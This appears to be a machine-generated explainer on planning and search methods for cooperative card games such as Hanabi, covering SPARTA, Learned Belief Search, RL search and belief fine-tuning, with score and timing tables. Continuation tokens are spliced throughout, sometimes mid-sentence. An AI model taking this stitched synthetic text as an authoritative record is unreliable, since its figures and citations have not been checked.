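Teams don't have this second advantage, because small corrections can leave them stuck below their best score, as in game E. Even in poker-like games, the method needs short ranges. The input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of decision points. ReBeL's designers call this intractable for Recon Chess, a form of chess where the players have very little common knowledge of the position.

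### When almost nothing is public

In the earlier example of two rescuers, suppose that only the passage of time is public. Each rescuer privately receives a new signal every minute, pointing to the left or right door, and each must choose a door at an agreed time. A rescuer could have seen two possible sequences of signals after one minute, four after two, eight after three, and 2ᵗ after *t* minutes. A planner who knows only the time has to choose a door for every possible sequence, so the number of possible prescriptions for each rescuer is 2 to the power of 2ᵗ.

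| Minutes | Decision points per rescuer | Prescriptions per rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

*Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kao and Subramanian, 2021) calls this growth doubly exponential. A private record gains one entry per step, the number of possible records grows exponentially with its length, and the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of records. Dibangoye and colleagues' planner faces this growth because it observes nothing during play except the step count.

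If the time step is public, the planner can at least ignore decision points that belong to other time steps. She can't do this if the time step isn't public, for example because a player can't tell how many turns her partner has had. Sokota, Farina and colleagues observe that in a game with no public information, the planner has to solve the whole game. Waiting until play has started doesn't help her, because there is no public information to narrow the problem.

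### What slows the growth

Public moves can shrink a range quickly. Suppose Ana names a colour and points to two of Ben's five cards. Each of those two cards must be one of the five kinds in that colour, and each of the other three must be one of the remaining 20 kinds. This leaves 5² × 20³, or 200,000, of the original 9.8 million hands, before counting copies. Her policy may rule out more, because she would have made a different move if she had seen some of those hands. Lerer and colleagues use a similar example, in which one hint reduces a range of 10 million to 100,000.

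This reduction doesn't always last. If Ben plays one of the two cards and draws a new one, the new card could again be any of 25 kinds, and the range grows back to about a million. A move also rules out nothing if the player would have made it no matter what she saw, or if her policy gives every action some small probability at every decision point. In the second case, the update makes some hands less likely but removes none from the list.

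Keeping a separate list for each player saves a lot of storage. In two-player Hanabi, Ana's moves depend on Ben's hand and on public information, so they affect only the list of hands Ben might have. The coordinator can keep two lists of up to 9.8 million hands instead of one list of up to 95 trillion pairs. The hands aren't quite independent because they come from the same deck, so Lerer and colleagues adjust the card counts whenever they compute one player's belief from the other's hand.

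This saves memory and makes updating faster, but each range is as long as before, so there are just as many prescriptions to choose from. With three players, the lists also separate less neatly, because each player sees two hands and her move may depend on both together. Her own range can then reach 95 trillion entries. For five players, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues count more than 5 × 10²⁷ possible deals with the same 50 cards.

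Symmetry can also shorten the list. In hold'em, the suits are interchangeable before any cards are on the table, so the 1,326 hands reduce to 169 types. Once public cards appear, a heart may be worth more than a spade, so part of this reduction is lost. Hanabi's five colours are also interchangeable at the start, which could shorten the list by a factor of up to 120. But the blueprint would have to treat all colours alike, and a team can gain by treating them differently. The Bayesian Action Decoder's convention for red and yellow hints breaks this symmetry.

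The coordinator could also use knowledge that the players share but that no public event revealed. Ana and Ben might each have seen the same card privately, each know that the other saw it, each know that the other knows this, and so on. If that chain continues without end, the card is common knowledge, and using it would shorten the range. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues note that finding common knowledge can require a lot of computation because the chain is endless. They plan from public events instead, which are easy to identify, but the range may then be longer than necessary.

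### Compressing what the players remember

If the victim stays put and all signals are equally reliable, the order of the signals doesn't matter. After ten minutes, each rescuer needs to remember only how many pointed left, a number from 0 to 10. That reduces her decision points from 1,024 to 11 and her prescriptions from about 10³⁰⁸ to 2¹¹, or 2,048, without hurting the team's performance. If the victim could move between the rooms, recent signals would matter more than old ones, and the count would no longer be enough.

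Kao and Subramanian work out how much a team can lose when such a summary is only approximately right. They require that a player can update her summary with new information without going back to the full record. The players' summaries, together with the public record, must also predict the next reward and the next observations almost as well as the full private records would. A prescription then assigns one action to each summary. The coordinator can summarise the public record in a similar way.

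Suppose that *m* steps remain in a game of *T* steps, and that no reward exceeds *R*. Let ε measure the error in predicting rewards and δ the error in predicting observations. The loss is then at most

- *m*(*m* + 1)/2 × (ε + *TR*δ) + (*m* + 1)ε for summaries of private records
- *m*(ε + *TR*δ) + ε for summaries of the public record

With 20 steps left, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the loss is at most 2.31 points for private summaries and at most 0.21 for public ones. The private limit is larger because private summaries restrict the prescriptions themselves. Restricting them at one step can cause a loss proportional to the time remaining, and these losses add up over the remaining steps. A real team might lose much less than either limit.

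The result helps only if someone can find a short, accurate summary. That seems unlikely in Hanabi. Ana's best hint can depend on whether Ben holds a blue 4 or a blue 5, so a summary that treats the two cards as the same is likely to lower the score.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, bound the computing time by making two extra assumptions about the game. The first is that players share part of what they have seen. If teammates report everything after a delay of three steps, for example, their private records never cover more than the last few steps. The shared record still grows, so the planner keeps only its recent part. This works if the observations reveal enough about the current state that old ones soon stop mattering, which is the second assumption, called observability. Planning then takes quasi-polynomial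 time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results to justify both assumptions.

The relaxed conditions allow larger errors on some histories as long as the average error is small, whereas Kao and Subramanian's conditions must hold for every history. This relaxation makes the faster planning possible, but it can lead to poor play in rare situations. Forgetting old information would also hurt play in Hanabi, where a hint from ten turns ago may be all a player knows about a card she still holds.

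The quasi-polynomial result also applies only to finding an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies that no player can improve much by changing only her own. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions about the structure of the game to find the best plan for a team.

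## How far did listing every possible hand get in Hanabi?

A five-card Hanabi hand has at most 9.8 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to list them all. In 2019 Lerer and colleagues built a search program that does this, called SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). SPARTA takes any blueprint the team has agreed on and tries to improve on it during play. Only one player searches in the single-agent version, while both can search in the multi-agent version, which takes much more computation.

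### When one player searches

Suppose the players agree before the game that Ana will search and Ben will always follow the blueprint. Ana keeps a list of every hand she might hold, with a probability for each. After each of Ben's moves, she removes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move. Hints rule out more hands, and each newly visible card changes the probabilities of those that remain. Since Ben never searches, Ana can treat his behavior as part of the rules of the game, which leaves her with an ordinary single-player planning problem.

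On her turn, she uses this list to run rollouts for each legal action. Many of her 20 or so actions are clearly bad, so after at least 100 rollouts for each, she stops testing any action whose average is more than two standard deviations below the best. She departs from the blueprint only if the best action beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points.

This threshold protects Ana from choosing a move that scored well by luck, because the highest of 20 noisy averages is often an overestimate. Together, the threshold and the early stopping cut the number of rollouts needed by a factor of ten. The threshold also improved the score when there were so many rollouts that noise should hardly have mattered. Lerer and colleagues suggest that the blueprint's moves may leave more for later searches to improve. Sokota, Farina and colleagues say that Ana departs from the blueprint on only a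 handful of turns.

Departing from the blueprint is risky because Ben will interpret Ana's move as if she were still following it. Her rollouts account for this risk by simulating how Ben will actually respond. If a move would mislead him into a bad play, that play lowers the move's average score.

The single-agent version doesn't need a public belief state, because Ana plans only for her current decision point. Sokota, Farina and colleagues group it with public-belief methods when they report their Hanabi experiments, but elsewhere in the paper they call it plain Monte Carlo search, the standard name for choosing actions by averaging rollouts. The single-agent version's scores are therefore evidence about searching from an exact private belief, and they don't show whether planning from public information helps.

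### Two players who search independently

Extending this search from one player to both fails because each player's list of possible hands is correct only if her partner follows the blueprint.

Suppose the blueprint has Ben give a hint whenever Ana holds a playable card that she doesn't know about. She does hold one, but Ben's search finds that discarding is worth slightly more, so he discards. Ana then rules out every hand for which the blueprint would have had him hint, including the one she holds. From then on, all her rollouts start from hands she doesn't have. After a few such mistakes, her list of possible hands may be empty.

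Lerer and colleagues tested independent search in an appendix, using a hand-written program called SmartBot as the blueprint. To stop the lists from running empty, they had each player allow for some uncertainty about whether her partner was following the blueprint. They also varied the threshold for departing from it. SmartBot averages 22.99 points without search and 24.21 with one searcher. With two independent searchers, the averages were:

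| Threshold for departing | Uncertainty 0.05 | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 points | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 points | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 points | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

With no threshold, searching lowered the team's score by between eight and ten points a game. A higher threshold makes departures rarer, so each player's beliefs about the other stay closer to the truth, but it also makes the players pass up real improvements. Even with the best of the 12 settings, the team scored about the same when both players searched as when only one did.

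Hu and colleagues found the same problem in a later program that replaces the list of hands with a neural network. Starting from a blueprint that scored 24.08, the program reached 24.48 when one player searched, but only 24.34 when both searched independently. Later methods let both players search by limiting how far each can move from the blueprint, whereas SPARTA had the players reconstruct each other's searches.

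### Replaying a partner's search

Ben can interpret a move that Ana found by searching if he knows what her search would have chosen in every situation she might have been in. In the multi-agent version, the players therefore agree in advance on the search procedure as well as the blueprint. They even agree on the random numbers, because two actions can be so close in value that a different sample of hands would change the choice. Facebook AI (2019), in its announcement of the program, explains how the first three turns work:

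1. Ana searches and moves. Nobody has acted before her, so she can work out her belief from the deck and the cards she sees.
2. Ben goes through every hand he might hold. For each one, he runs the search Ana would have run if she had been looking at it, and strikes out the hand if that search picks a different move from the one she made. This gives him a correct belief, and he uses it to search for his own move.
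3. Ana goes through every hand she might hold and runs Ben's search for each. But his search depended on what he believed about his own cards, so she first has to repeat everything he did in step 2.

Ana therefore has to rerun her first search for millions of hands that she can see Ben doesn't have. If Ben thinks he may be holding a red 5, that possibility affects his choice, so Ana can't reproduce the choice without considering it. By the end, both players know the complete prescription that her search implied.

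Replaying a search for the whole range takes too much computation early in the game, so Lerer and colleagues set a cap on the range. Under the simplest rule, a player would search only when her range is below the cap and otherwise follow the blueprint. The team might then search less often than with a single searcher, because the range is often far above any practical cap.

The solution was to let a player search first and postpone the replay. Suppose the cap is 10,000 hands. Ana searches on the first turn and tells Ben which two of his cards are red, which leaves 200,000 possible hands (ignoring the number of copies of each card). That is too many to replay, so Ben follows the blueprint, which has him give a hint. Ana can interpret a blueprint move directly, so her belief stays exact and she may search again. This time she points out his 1s, which are one of the red cards and one other card.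 The first must be the red 1, the other red card has four possibilities, the other 1 has four, and the remaining two cards have 16 each, which makes 4,096 hands. Both players can now replay her two searches for the hands that remain, and Ben is free to search.

The postponed range never grows, because it concerns the hand Ben held on that earlier turn. Cards he draws later don't add to it, and any card he plays or discards from that hand becomes public. Both players can compute the size of the range from public information, so they always agree on who may search, and at least one of them always can. If the cap is zero, nobody replays Ana's searches, so Ben follows the blueprint for the whole game and the method reduces to the single-agent version.

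### What the guarantee promises

Lerer and colleagues prove that neither version can do much worse than the blueprint on average, provided there are enough rollouts:

average score with search ≥ average score of the blueprint − 2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*

Here *T* is the greatest number of turns in a game, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, |*A*| is the number of actions, and *N* is the number of rollouts per move, divided equally among the actions.

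The proof first bounds the loss from searching on a single move. A player who chooses the action with the highest estimate can lose at most twice the largest error in her estimates, since she may have overrated that action and underrated the blueprint's. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, *N*, and a standard bound on averages limits the expected loss to 2Δ|*A*|/√*N* per move. The proof then considers a team that searches on the first turn only, then on the first two turns, and so on. Each added search lowers the expected score by at most the same amount, provided the searcher has a correct belief about the game so far, whoever searched earlier, which independent search does not guarantee.

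For realistic numbers of rollouts, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With 20 actions, scores from 0 to 25, 60 turns and 10,000 rollouts per move, it allows a loss of 600 points. A tighter expression in the proof still allows about 180. Lowering the bound to 0.1 points would take 360 billion rollouts per move. The theorem is still valuable because it shows that the only source of loss is noise in the estimates, which more rollouts can reduce. The evidence that about 10,000 rollouts are enough comes from experiments, in which the searcher's estimate of the final score started at the blueprint's average and rose steadily through the game.

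The theorem also compares search only with the blueprint. It doesn't guarantee that two searchers will beat one, or that either version will come close to the best joint policy. Both versions choose one move at a time and assume that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* points out that they therefore can't find joint deviations.

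In the red-and-blue game, for example, SPARTA can't improve on a blueprint in which Ana always plays left and Ben always guesses red. Ana's rollouts give both moves the same value, so she has no reason to start signalling. Multi-agent SPARTA calculates a complete prescription, but only to interpret a move after somebody has made it.

### How much the searches added

Lerer and colleagues tried SPARTA on four blueprints for two-player Hanabi, with a cap of 2,000 for the multi-agent version.

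| Blueprint | No search | One searcher | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, written by hand | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| CloneBot, trained to imitate a searcher | 23.32 | 24.37 | not reported |
| A network trained by Q-learning | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

The Simplified Action Decoder, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest published average score at the time. One searcher raised that average by 0.45 points, and a second raised it by another 0.08. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% with one searcher and 75.5% with two. For all three blueprints tested with both one and two searchers, the first searcher provided more than four-fifths of the total gain. That searcher doesn't use public beliefs, so most of SPARTA's improvement came without them. Even SmartBot with one searcher beat every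 learned program that played without search.

CloneBot was an attempt to get the benefits of search without having to search during play. It was a network trained to imitate the searching player in 1.3 million games where one player searched with SmartBot as the blueprint. CloneBot kept about a quarter of the gain from search. A new search that used CloneBot as its blueprint scored 24.37, compared with 24.21 for a search based on SmartBot. In principle, a team could repeat this cycle to extend the effect of search to both players and to later moves, but the process isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

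Facebook AI described the strongest version as better than elite human players, but based this on estimates from experienced players, not a match. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how well the best people play. The experienced players estimated that top teams might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of two-player games if they aimed for them. The program's 75.5% is impressive by comparison, especially since it maximises its average score rather than its chance of a perfect score.

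Later experiments showed more clearly that the first searcher helps than that the second does. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* reran SPARTA on a blueprint that averaged 24.23. One searcher raised this to 24.57 and two raised it to 24.61, over 2,000 games each. The difference of 0.04 is about the size of its standard error. In a harder variant with only two hint tokens, the average score was 22.99 without search, 23.60 with one searcher and 23.67 with two, again a small difference for that number of games. The original gain of 0.08 was several times its standard error, so the second searcher probably helps, but not by much.

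A better blueprint could make up for having only one player search. Hu and colleagues trained a larger network for 72 hours, after which it averaged 24.42 without search. With one player searching, it averaged 24.66, more than the 24.61 that two searchers achieved with the weaker blueprint in 2019. Ataraxos, a recent program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues in which both players search, averaged 24.654, a difference within the margin of error.

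Hu and colleagues also ran a single searcher on three weaker blueprints. Search raised the score of the weakest, which had trained for only an hour, from 15.38 to 19.53. Across all four blueprints, a single searcher recovered 41% to 58% of the points the blueprint was losing. Search therefore adds fewer points to better blueprints mainly because they have fewer left to gain.

### What the second searcher cost

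The size of the cap determines how often the team can search and how much computation it uses. Lerer and colleagues measured this with SmartBot as the blueprint.

| Cap on the range | Turns with search | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one searcher) | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
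| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

Going from one searcher to a cap of 10,000 takes 1,200 times as many rollouts and gains 0.27 points. Most of that gain comes at the lower caps. Raising the cap from 2,000 to 10,000 more than triples the rollouts and adds another 0.02 points, which could be chance. The highest cap is about a thousandth of the largest possible range, but it allows search on 86% of turns because the players can wait for public information to shorten the list.

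A game took about 2 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) with one searcher and 90 when both players searched with a cap of 10,000. If the work divided evenly over one of the 40-core machines that Lerer and colleagues used, a game would take three minutes with one searcher and two and a quarter hours with both. This 45-fold increase is much smaller than the increase in rollouts, and their paper doesn't explain the difference. Sokota, Farina and colleagues list 3 seconds per move for one searcher and 450 for the multi-agent version, on newer hardware and with a different blueprint.

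Hu and colleagues identify three steps that also slow the single-agent version: checking the blueprint for every hand on the list after each move, playing every rollout to the end of the game, and replaying the game so far for each sampled hand to reconstruct the partner network's memory. The first becomes a serious problem with six- or seven-card hands. In the standard game, though, these steps take far less computation than the multi-agent version, because none of them requires repeating a whole search for every hand in the range.

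Adding players greatly increases the computation needed for the replay, because each player sees more hands. Suppose public information has narrowed each player's hand to 1,000 possibilities. With two players, Ben would have to replay Ana's search 1,000 times. If a third player, Cara, joins, Ana's choice may depend on both Ben's hand and Cara's, so Ben would have to replay the search for a million combinations. He can see Cara's hand, but he can't use it to shorten the list, because she can't see it and has to arrive at the same prescription. A fourth player would raise the number to a billion, and the team would rarely get below the cap.

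Lerer and colleagues therefore reported only single-agent search for larger teams. With the Simplified Action Decoder as the blueprint, this search raised the average score from 23.99 to 24.61 with three players, from 23.81 to 24.49 with four, and from 23.01 to 23.91 with five. Some hand-written bots do better at these team sizes by encoding instructions in their hints. In the five-player game, the searcher makes only about one move in five, and the other four players always follow the blueprint.

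## Can neural networks make public-belief search affordable?

Keeping an exact list of possible hands is practical for standard Hanabi but for very little beyond it. With seven-card hands, storing the probabilities alone would take about 24 gigabytes, at four bytes each. In 2021 the team that built SPARTA replaced the list with a neural network. Two other projects soon used networks to choose actions for a whole range of possible hands at once and to keep beliefs accurate while both players search. Newer programs outperform all three methods but still use some of their components.

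### Generating hands card by card

SPARTA stores a probability for every hand Ana might hold, but her rollouts only need a sample of them. Hu and colleagues trained a network to produce that sample directly, and called the method Learned Belief Search. The network takes in what Ana has seen so far and generates a hand she might hold, one card at a time. For the first position it outputs 25 probabilities, one for each kind of card, and the program draws a card from them. The program then feeds that card back into the network before drawing the next one. For a five-card hand at decision point *d*, this gives

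P(*c*₁, …, *c*₅ | *d*) = P(*c*₁ | *d*) × P(*c*₂ | *d*, *c*₁) × … × P(*c*₅ | *d*, *c*₁, …, *c*₄)

Any distribution over hands can be written this way, so unlike the Bayesian Action Decoder, the method doesn't have to treat the positions as independent. If the network has just generated the red 5, it can assign the red 5 almost no probability in the remaining positions. Each extra card in a hand adds only one step through the network, while it would make an exact list of hands 25 times as long.

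Training does not require calculations by Bayes' rule. The blueprint plays many games with itself and the simulator records every hand, so each turn supplies an example of what a player had seen and what she was holding. Hu and colleagues adjust the network to give the true hands a higher probability. In this way, the network also learns the team's conventions. For example, if the blueprint uses a colour hint to point to a single card only when that card is playable, every such hint in the training games comes with a playable card, and the network learns to generate one.

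Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues later used the same design in the Hanabi version of Ataraxos. Their belief network has about 7 million adjustable weights and took a day to train on one graphics processor. A full list of seven-card hands has nearly 900 times as many entries as the network has weights.

### Faster rollouts

Exact search also spends time playing every rollout to the end of the game. Learned Belief Search can stop a rollout after a few moves and add a network's estimate of the points still to come. The network has learned how well the blueprint usually does from a given situation. Shorter rollouts take less computation and their results vary less by chance, but any error in the network's estimate also affects the calculated value of the action.

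Reconstructing the memory of Ben's network also takes time, because that memory depends on Ana's hand. For every hand she samples, Ana has to run his network again from the first turn. Forty turns into a game, that means 40 runs for each sampled hand before its rollout can begin.

Hu and colleagues avoided this by feeding only public information to the recurrent part of the policy network, which holds the memory. The memory is then the same whatever cards Ana holds, so she computes it once. A separate part without memory takes in the private cards on the current turn, and the network combines the outputs of both parts to choose an action.

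This restricts the policy because a player can't remember private observations from one turn to the next. The restriction probably matters little in Hanabi, because Ben can still see the cards left in Ana's hand, and any card she has played or discarded is public. It would matter more in a game where players briefly see things that never become public.

### Five, six and seven cards

Hu and colleagues compared their method with single-agent SPARTA, which uses the exact list. One player searched in each case, and the times are for a whole game.

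| Cards per hand | Learned belief | Exact list |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 24.48 in 47 seconds | 24.52 in 215 seconds |
| Six | 24.76 in 42 seconds | 24.82 in 1,747 seconds |
| Seven, with fewer hints | 24.26 | ran out of memory |

With five cards, the blueprint averaged 24.08 without search, so the learned belief kept 91% of the gain from exact search in less than a quarter of the time. Other settings were faster but gained less. The fastest used about a thirty-sixth of the computation and kept 55% of the gain.

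With a sixth card, exact search took eight times as long, while search with the learned belief took slightly less time. Exact search slowed by less than the 25-fold growth in the list, presumably because the rollouts take about as long whatever the list's length. The learned belief scored 0.06 points lower than exact search, compared with 0.04 lower for five cards.

The seven-card result is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues also cut the number of hint tokens from eight to four. The six-card scores suggest that larger hands make the game easier, so fewer hints keep it from becoming too easy. But this means the drop in score from 24.76 to 24.26 doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hidden card. A better comparison is with the blueprint for the same game, which averaged 23.67. Search recovered 44% of the points this blueprint lost, almost the same share as in the five-card game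 (43%). Because there was no exact search for comparison, we don't know how much of the possible gain the network missed.

### A belief about the wrong partner

Adding a second searcher lowered the five-card average from 24.48 to 24.34, because the belief network had learned from games in which everyone followed the blueprint. When Ben's search leads him to a move that differs from the blueprint's, Ana's network still generates hands for which the blueprint would have made that move, and her rollouts start from those hands. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, lists among the method's assumptions that the partner uses the same blueprint as in training.

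SPARTA's exact list of possible hands has the same weakness when two players search independently, but that list may eventually become empty, which shows that something has gone wrong. A network gives every combination of cards some probability, however small, so Ana keeps receiving plausible hands and has no sign that they are wrong.

Learned Belief Search therefore lets one player search from her own private belief with less computation. It doesn't plan from public information. To do that, a program has to choose actions for every possible set of private information a player could have, and both players have to know those choices.

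### Changes that pay only together

Even with perfect beliefs, a player who searches alone assumes that her partner will follow the blueprint on every later turn, which rules out joint deviations. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger and colleagues define a joint deviation over two consecutive moves as one where Ana gains by switching to a new action if and only if Ben then switches to a particular reply that he would not choose under the blueprint.

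For example, Ana and Ben could use a red hint to mean "keep this card" instead of "play it." If only Ben adopts the new meaning, Ana plays a card he wanted her to keep. If only Ana adopts it, she holds back a card she should have played. Either way, the change will look like a mistake in rollouts that keep one partner on the blueprint.

Listing such changes is impractical. Even if replies can't depend on private cards, there are about 20²⁰ ways to assign one of 20 replies to each of 20 first moves. Fickinger and colleagues give a formula for this number that multiplies each player's number of possible situations by her number of actions, but it gives a different figure, about 4 × 10¹⁶ with 9.8 million hands for each player.

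### Training the policy during the game

Fickinger and colleagues don't list plans. Their method, RL search, continues to train the blueprint's network during the game, using reinforcement learning on positions that could have arisen by now. The network started out as a compromise that had to play every position in Hanabi reasonably well. A few thousand further adjustments specialise it for the next few moves. (Continuing to train a network on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning.)

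The blueprint is a Q-network, which estimates the final result of each action and plays the one with the highest estimate. When both players search, the method works like this:

1. The program draws histories from the public belief, so the samples include many hands for each player.
2. It plays each history forward for a few moves. Both players mostly choose the action that looks best, but sometimes try one at random.
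3. It adds up the points scored on the way and the network's estimate of what follows.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimates closer to those totals. Some examples from the original training are mixed in to keep the network stable.
5. It tests the new policy against the blueprint on 10,000 simulated games, and the players adopt it for the next few moves only if it scores better by a set margin.

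The result is a complete prescription for both players. The program runs the network once to find what the prescription assigns to any decision point. Training the network on a particular hand also changes its output for similar hands, so the program doesn't have to consider all 9.8 million separately. Fickinger and colleagues contrast this with tabular search, which computes a separate answer for each situation it reaches.

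The search can find joint deviations because Ana and Ben both change how they play during training. If Ana tries an unusual hint and Ben happens to try the right unusual reply, the estimates for both moves go up. A single-agent version of RL search can't find joint deviations because it changes only the searching player's moves and keeps the partner on the blueprint.

The training may still fail. At first Ben mostly gives his usual replies, which lower the estimated value of Ana's new hint. The method uses independent Q-learning, in which each player treats the other as part of the environment, and this kind of learning solved only three of the six Tiny Hanabi games. A good blueprint gives RL search a much better starting point, but the search still proceeds by small adjustments, and Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that a weak blueprint may trap it near a poor solution.

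In principle, each player can run this search independently because it uses only public information. In the experiments, the program ran it once and gave both players the result. Two separate runs would need the same random numbers and identical arithmetic, since a tiny difference early in the 10,000 adjustments could grow into a different policy.

### Eight hints and two

Fickinger and colleagues compared RL search with SPARTA, using the same blueprints, on standard Hanabi and on a harder version with only two hint tokens. Each entry gives the average score and the share of perfect games over 2,000 games.

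| Hint tokens | Method | One searcher | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | SPARTA | 24.57 (73.9%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |
| Eight | RL search | 24.59 (75.1%) | 24.62 (75.9%) |
| Two | SPARTA | 23.60 (25.9%) | 23.67 (26.9%) |
| Two | RL search | 23.61 (27.9%) | 23.76 (31.0%) |

Without search, the blueprints averaged 24.23 points with eight tokens and 22.99 with two, and played 63.2% and 17.5% perfect games.

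In the standard game, the differences between the two methods are too small to be meaningful. With two tokens, RL search by both players beat the multi-agent version of SPARTA by 0.09 points, a little under twice the standard error of the difference. The increase in the share of perfect games is stronger evidence, at about four percentage points, or nearly three times its standard error.

When only one player used RL search, it gained almost nothing over SPARTA, even though it looked three moves ahead and SPARTA only one. The advantage appeared only when the search planned for both players together, as one would expect if joint deviations were responsible. The evidence is indirect, since Fickinger and colleagues didn't measure how often the players deviated jointly or how much they gained by doing so. Joint deviations would plausibly matter more with two hint tokens, because the team can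 give few hints and gains more from putting extra meaning into each.

The times per move show a high starting price and slow growth:

| Method | Looks ahead | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, one searcher | One move | 4 seconds |
| RL search, one searcher | One move | 69 seconds |
| RL search, one searcher | Three moves | 88 seconds |
| RL search, both players | Two moves, one each | 180 seconds |

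The one-move version of RL search also used more hardware than SPARTA, running on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors instead of five cores and one graphics processor. But looking three moves ahead instead of one added only 19 seconds. In a tabular search, each extra move multiplies the possibilities by about 500, counting the cards that players may draw. At 180 seconds a move, RL search would still take three hours to play a 60-turn game, while Learned Belief Search finished a game in less than a minute.

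RL search by both players also depended on exact beliefs. Once the players adopt a new policy, the program has to work out what each move under that policy reveals. If it has a list of the possible hands, it can run the new network once for each, which takes far less computation than SPARTA's replay of a whole search for each hand. Because it needs that list, RL search in this form could not handle hands larger than the standard size.

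### A belief that follows the policy

Learned beliefs can't simply replace the list here. A belief network's predictions assume the policy it was trained on, but the purpose of RL search is to change that policy during play. One could try to train a belief network that takes the players' current policy as an input, but that policy is itself a network with millions of weights, and as of 2022 nobody had made this work.

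Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, found a way around the problem. They retrain the belief network during the game, after the players have settled on a policy for the current turn. The network for this purpose sees only public information and generates the hands of both players. At each turn:

1. The program uses the latest belief network to generate many possible histories up to the previous move.
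2. It moves each history forward one step, with the player acting as the new policy prescribes.
3. It notes what everyone would see as a result.
4. It trains the belief network on these pairs, to generate the hidden cards from the public result.

After the real move, the program feeds what everyone saw into the retrained network and samples from it. The network learns the policy's effect from its training samples, because the policy determined which hands led to which moves. It never receives a description of the policy.

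The red-and-blue game shows what the retraining does. Suppose the blueprint has Ana always play left, but the team's search has just produced "left if red, right if blue". A belief network trained on the blueprint would generate red and blue equally often after she plays left, because the blueprint plays left with either color. Now the program generates 1,000 histories, about half of them with red, and applies the new rule, which pairs every red history with left and every blue one with right. After training on these pairs, the network generates red whenever it receives left.

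Working forward one step at a time also avoids having to simulate whole games from the first deal and keep those that match everything seen so far. Forty turns into a game, the program would almost never find a match that way. Another alternative, particle filtering, keeps a fixed collection of possible histories and drops those that the latest move rules out. That collection can become empty, and the program can't add hands that were never in it. A network, however, can generate hands that were not in its training samples.

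The drawback is that errors can accumulate, because each turn's training examples start from the previous turn's belief. If that belief is slightly wrong, the examples will be too.

### How much better the beliefs became

Sokota, Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the beliefs by cross-entropy per card, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the belief gave to the actual card. Lower is better. They compared their method with the original belief network and with a simple calculation that uses only the rules of the game and ignores what the players' moves imply. Each row covers 300 games, with standard errors of 0.01.

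| Who searches | Rules only | Belief network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| One player | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| Both players | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The middle row has lower values throughout because its belief covers only one hand and can use what the other player sees. The other rows show beliefs about both hands based only on public information.

If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in this field, the typical probability given to the true card in the bottom row rose from about 16% to 20%. Fine-tuning helped about twice as much in that row as it did when nobody searched, which is consistent with the original network tracking the wrong policy.

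The top row shows an improvement even though the policy hadn't changed and the network had already trained almost as far as it could on an endless supply of new games. The likely reason is that a network of fixed size can't represent the right belief for every position in Hanabi, but it can do better on the few that could arise next. In a separate test with fixed policies, 100 training steps gave part of the benefit and 1,000 gave all of it. The main experiments used 10,000 steps per decision, so some of that computation may have been unnecessary.

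More accurate beliefs led to better play. In the standard game, the blueprint averaged 24.23. When both players used RL search, the average was 24.62 with exact beliefs, 24.35 with the original belief network and 24.58 after fine-tuning. Search with the original network therefore achieved about a third of the gain possible with exact beliefs, and fine-tuning raised that to nine-tenths. With two hint tokens, the blueprint averaged 22.99, and search averaged 23.76 with exact beliefs, 23.35 with the original network and 23.69 after fine-tuning.

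Part of the damage arose because the step meant to catch bad policies relied on the same inaccurate beliefs as the search. RL search checks a new policy against the blueprint in games simulated from the current belief, so a policy could pass by doing well in positions that the players were not really in. Sokota, Hu and colleagues compared the expected gains under each kind of belief and found that, with the original network, RL search overestimated them throughout the game. After fine-tuning, the expected gains were close to those with exact beliefs, apart from some overestimation late in the game.

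### Back to seven cards

Fine-tuning let both players search in the seven-card game with four hint tokens, where nobody could compute an exact belief. Sokota, Hu and colleagues describe this as the first successful search from approximate public beliefs in such a setting. The Bayesian Action Decoder also approximated public beliefs, but it didn't search. Sokota, Farina and colleagues later listed the times per move and added a case where only one player searched, using SPARTA with a learned belief. This method is close to Learned Belief Search.

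| Method | Who searches | Time per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, learned belief | One player | 1 second | 24.17 |
| RL search, learned belief | One player | 35 seconds | 24.14 |
| RL search, fine-tuned belief | One player | 100 seconds | 24.18 |
| RL search, learned belief | Both players | not reported | 23.71 |
| RL search, fine-tuned belief | Both players | 310 seconds | 24.18 |

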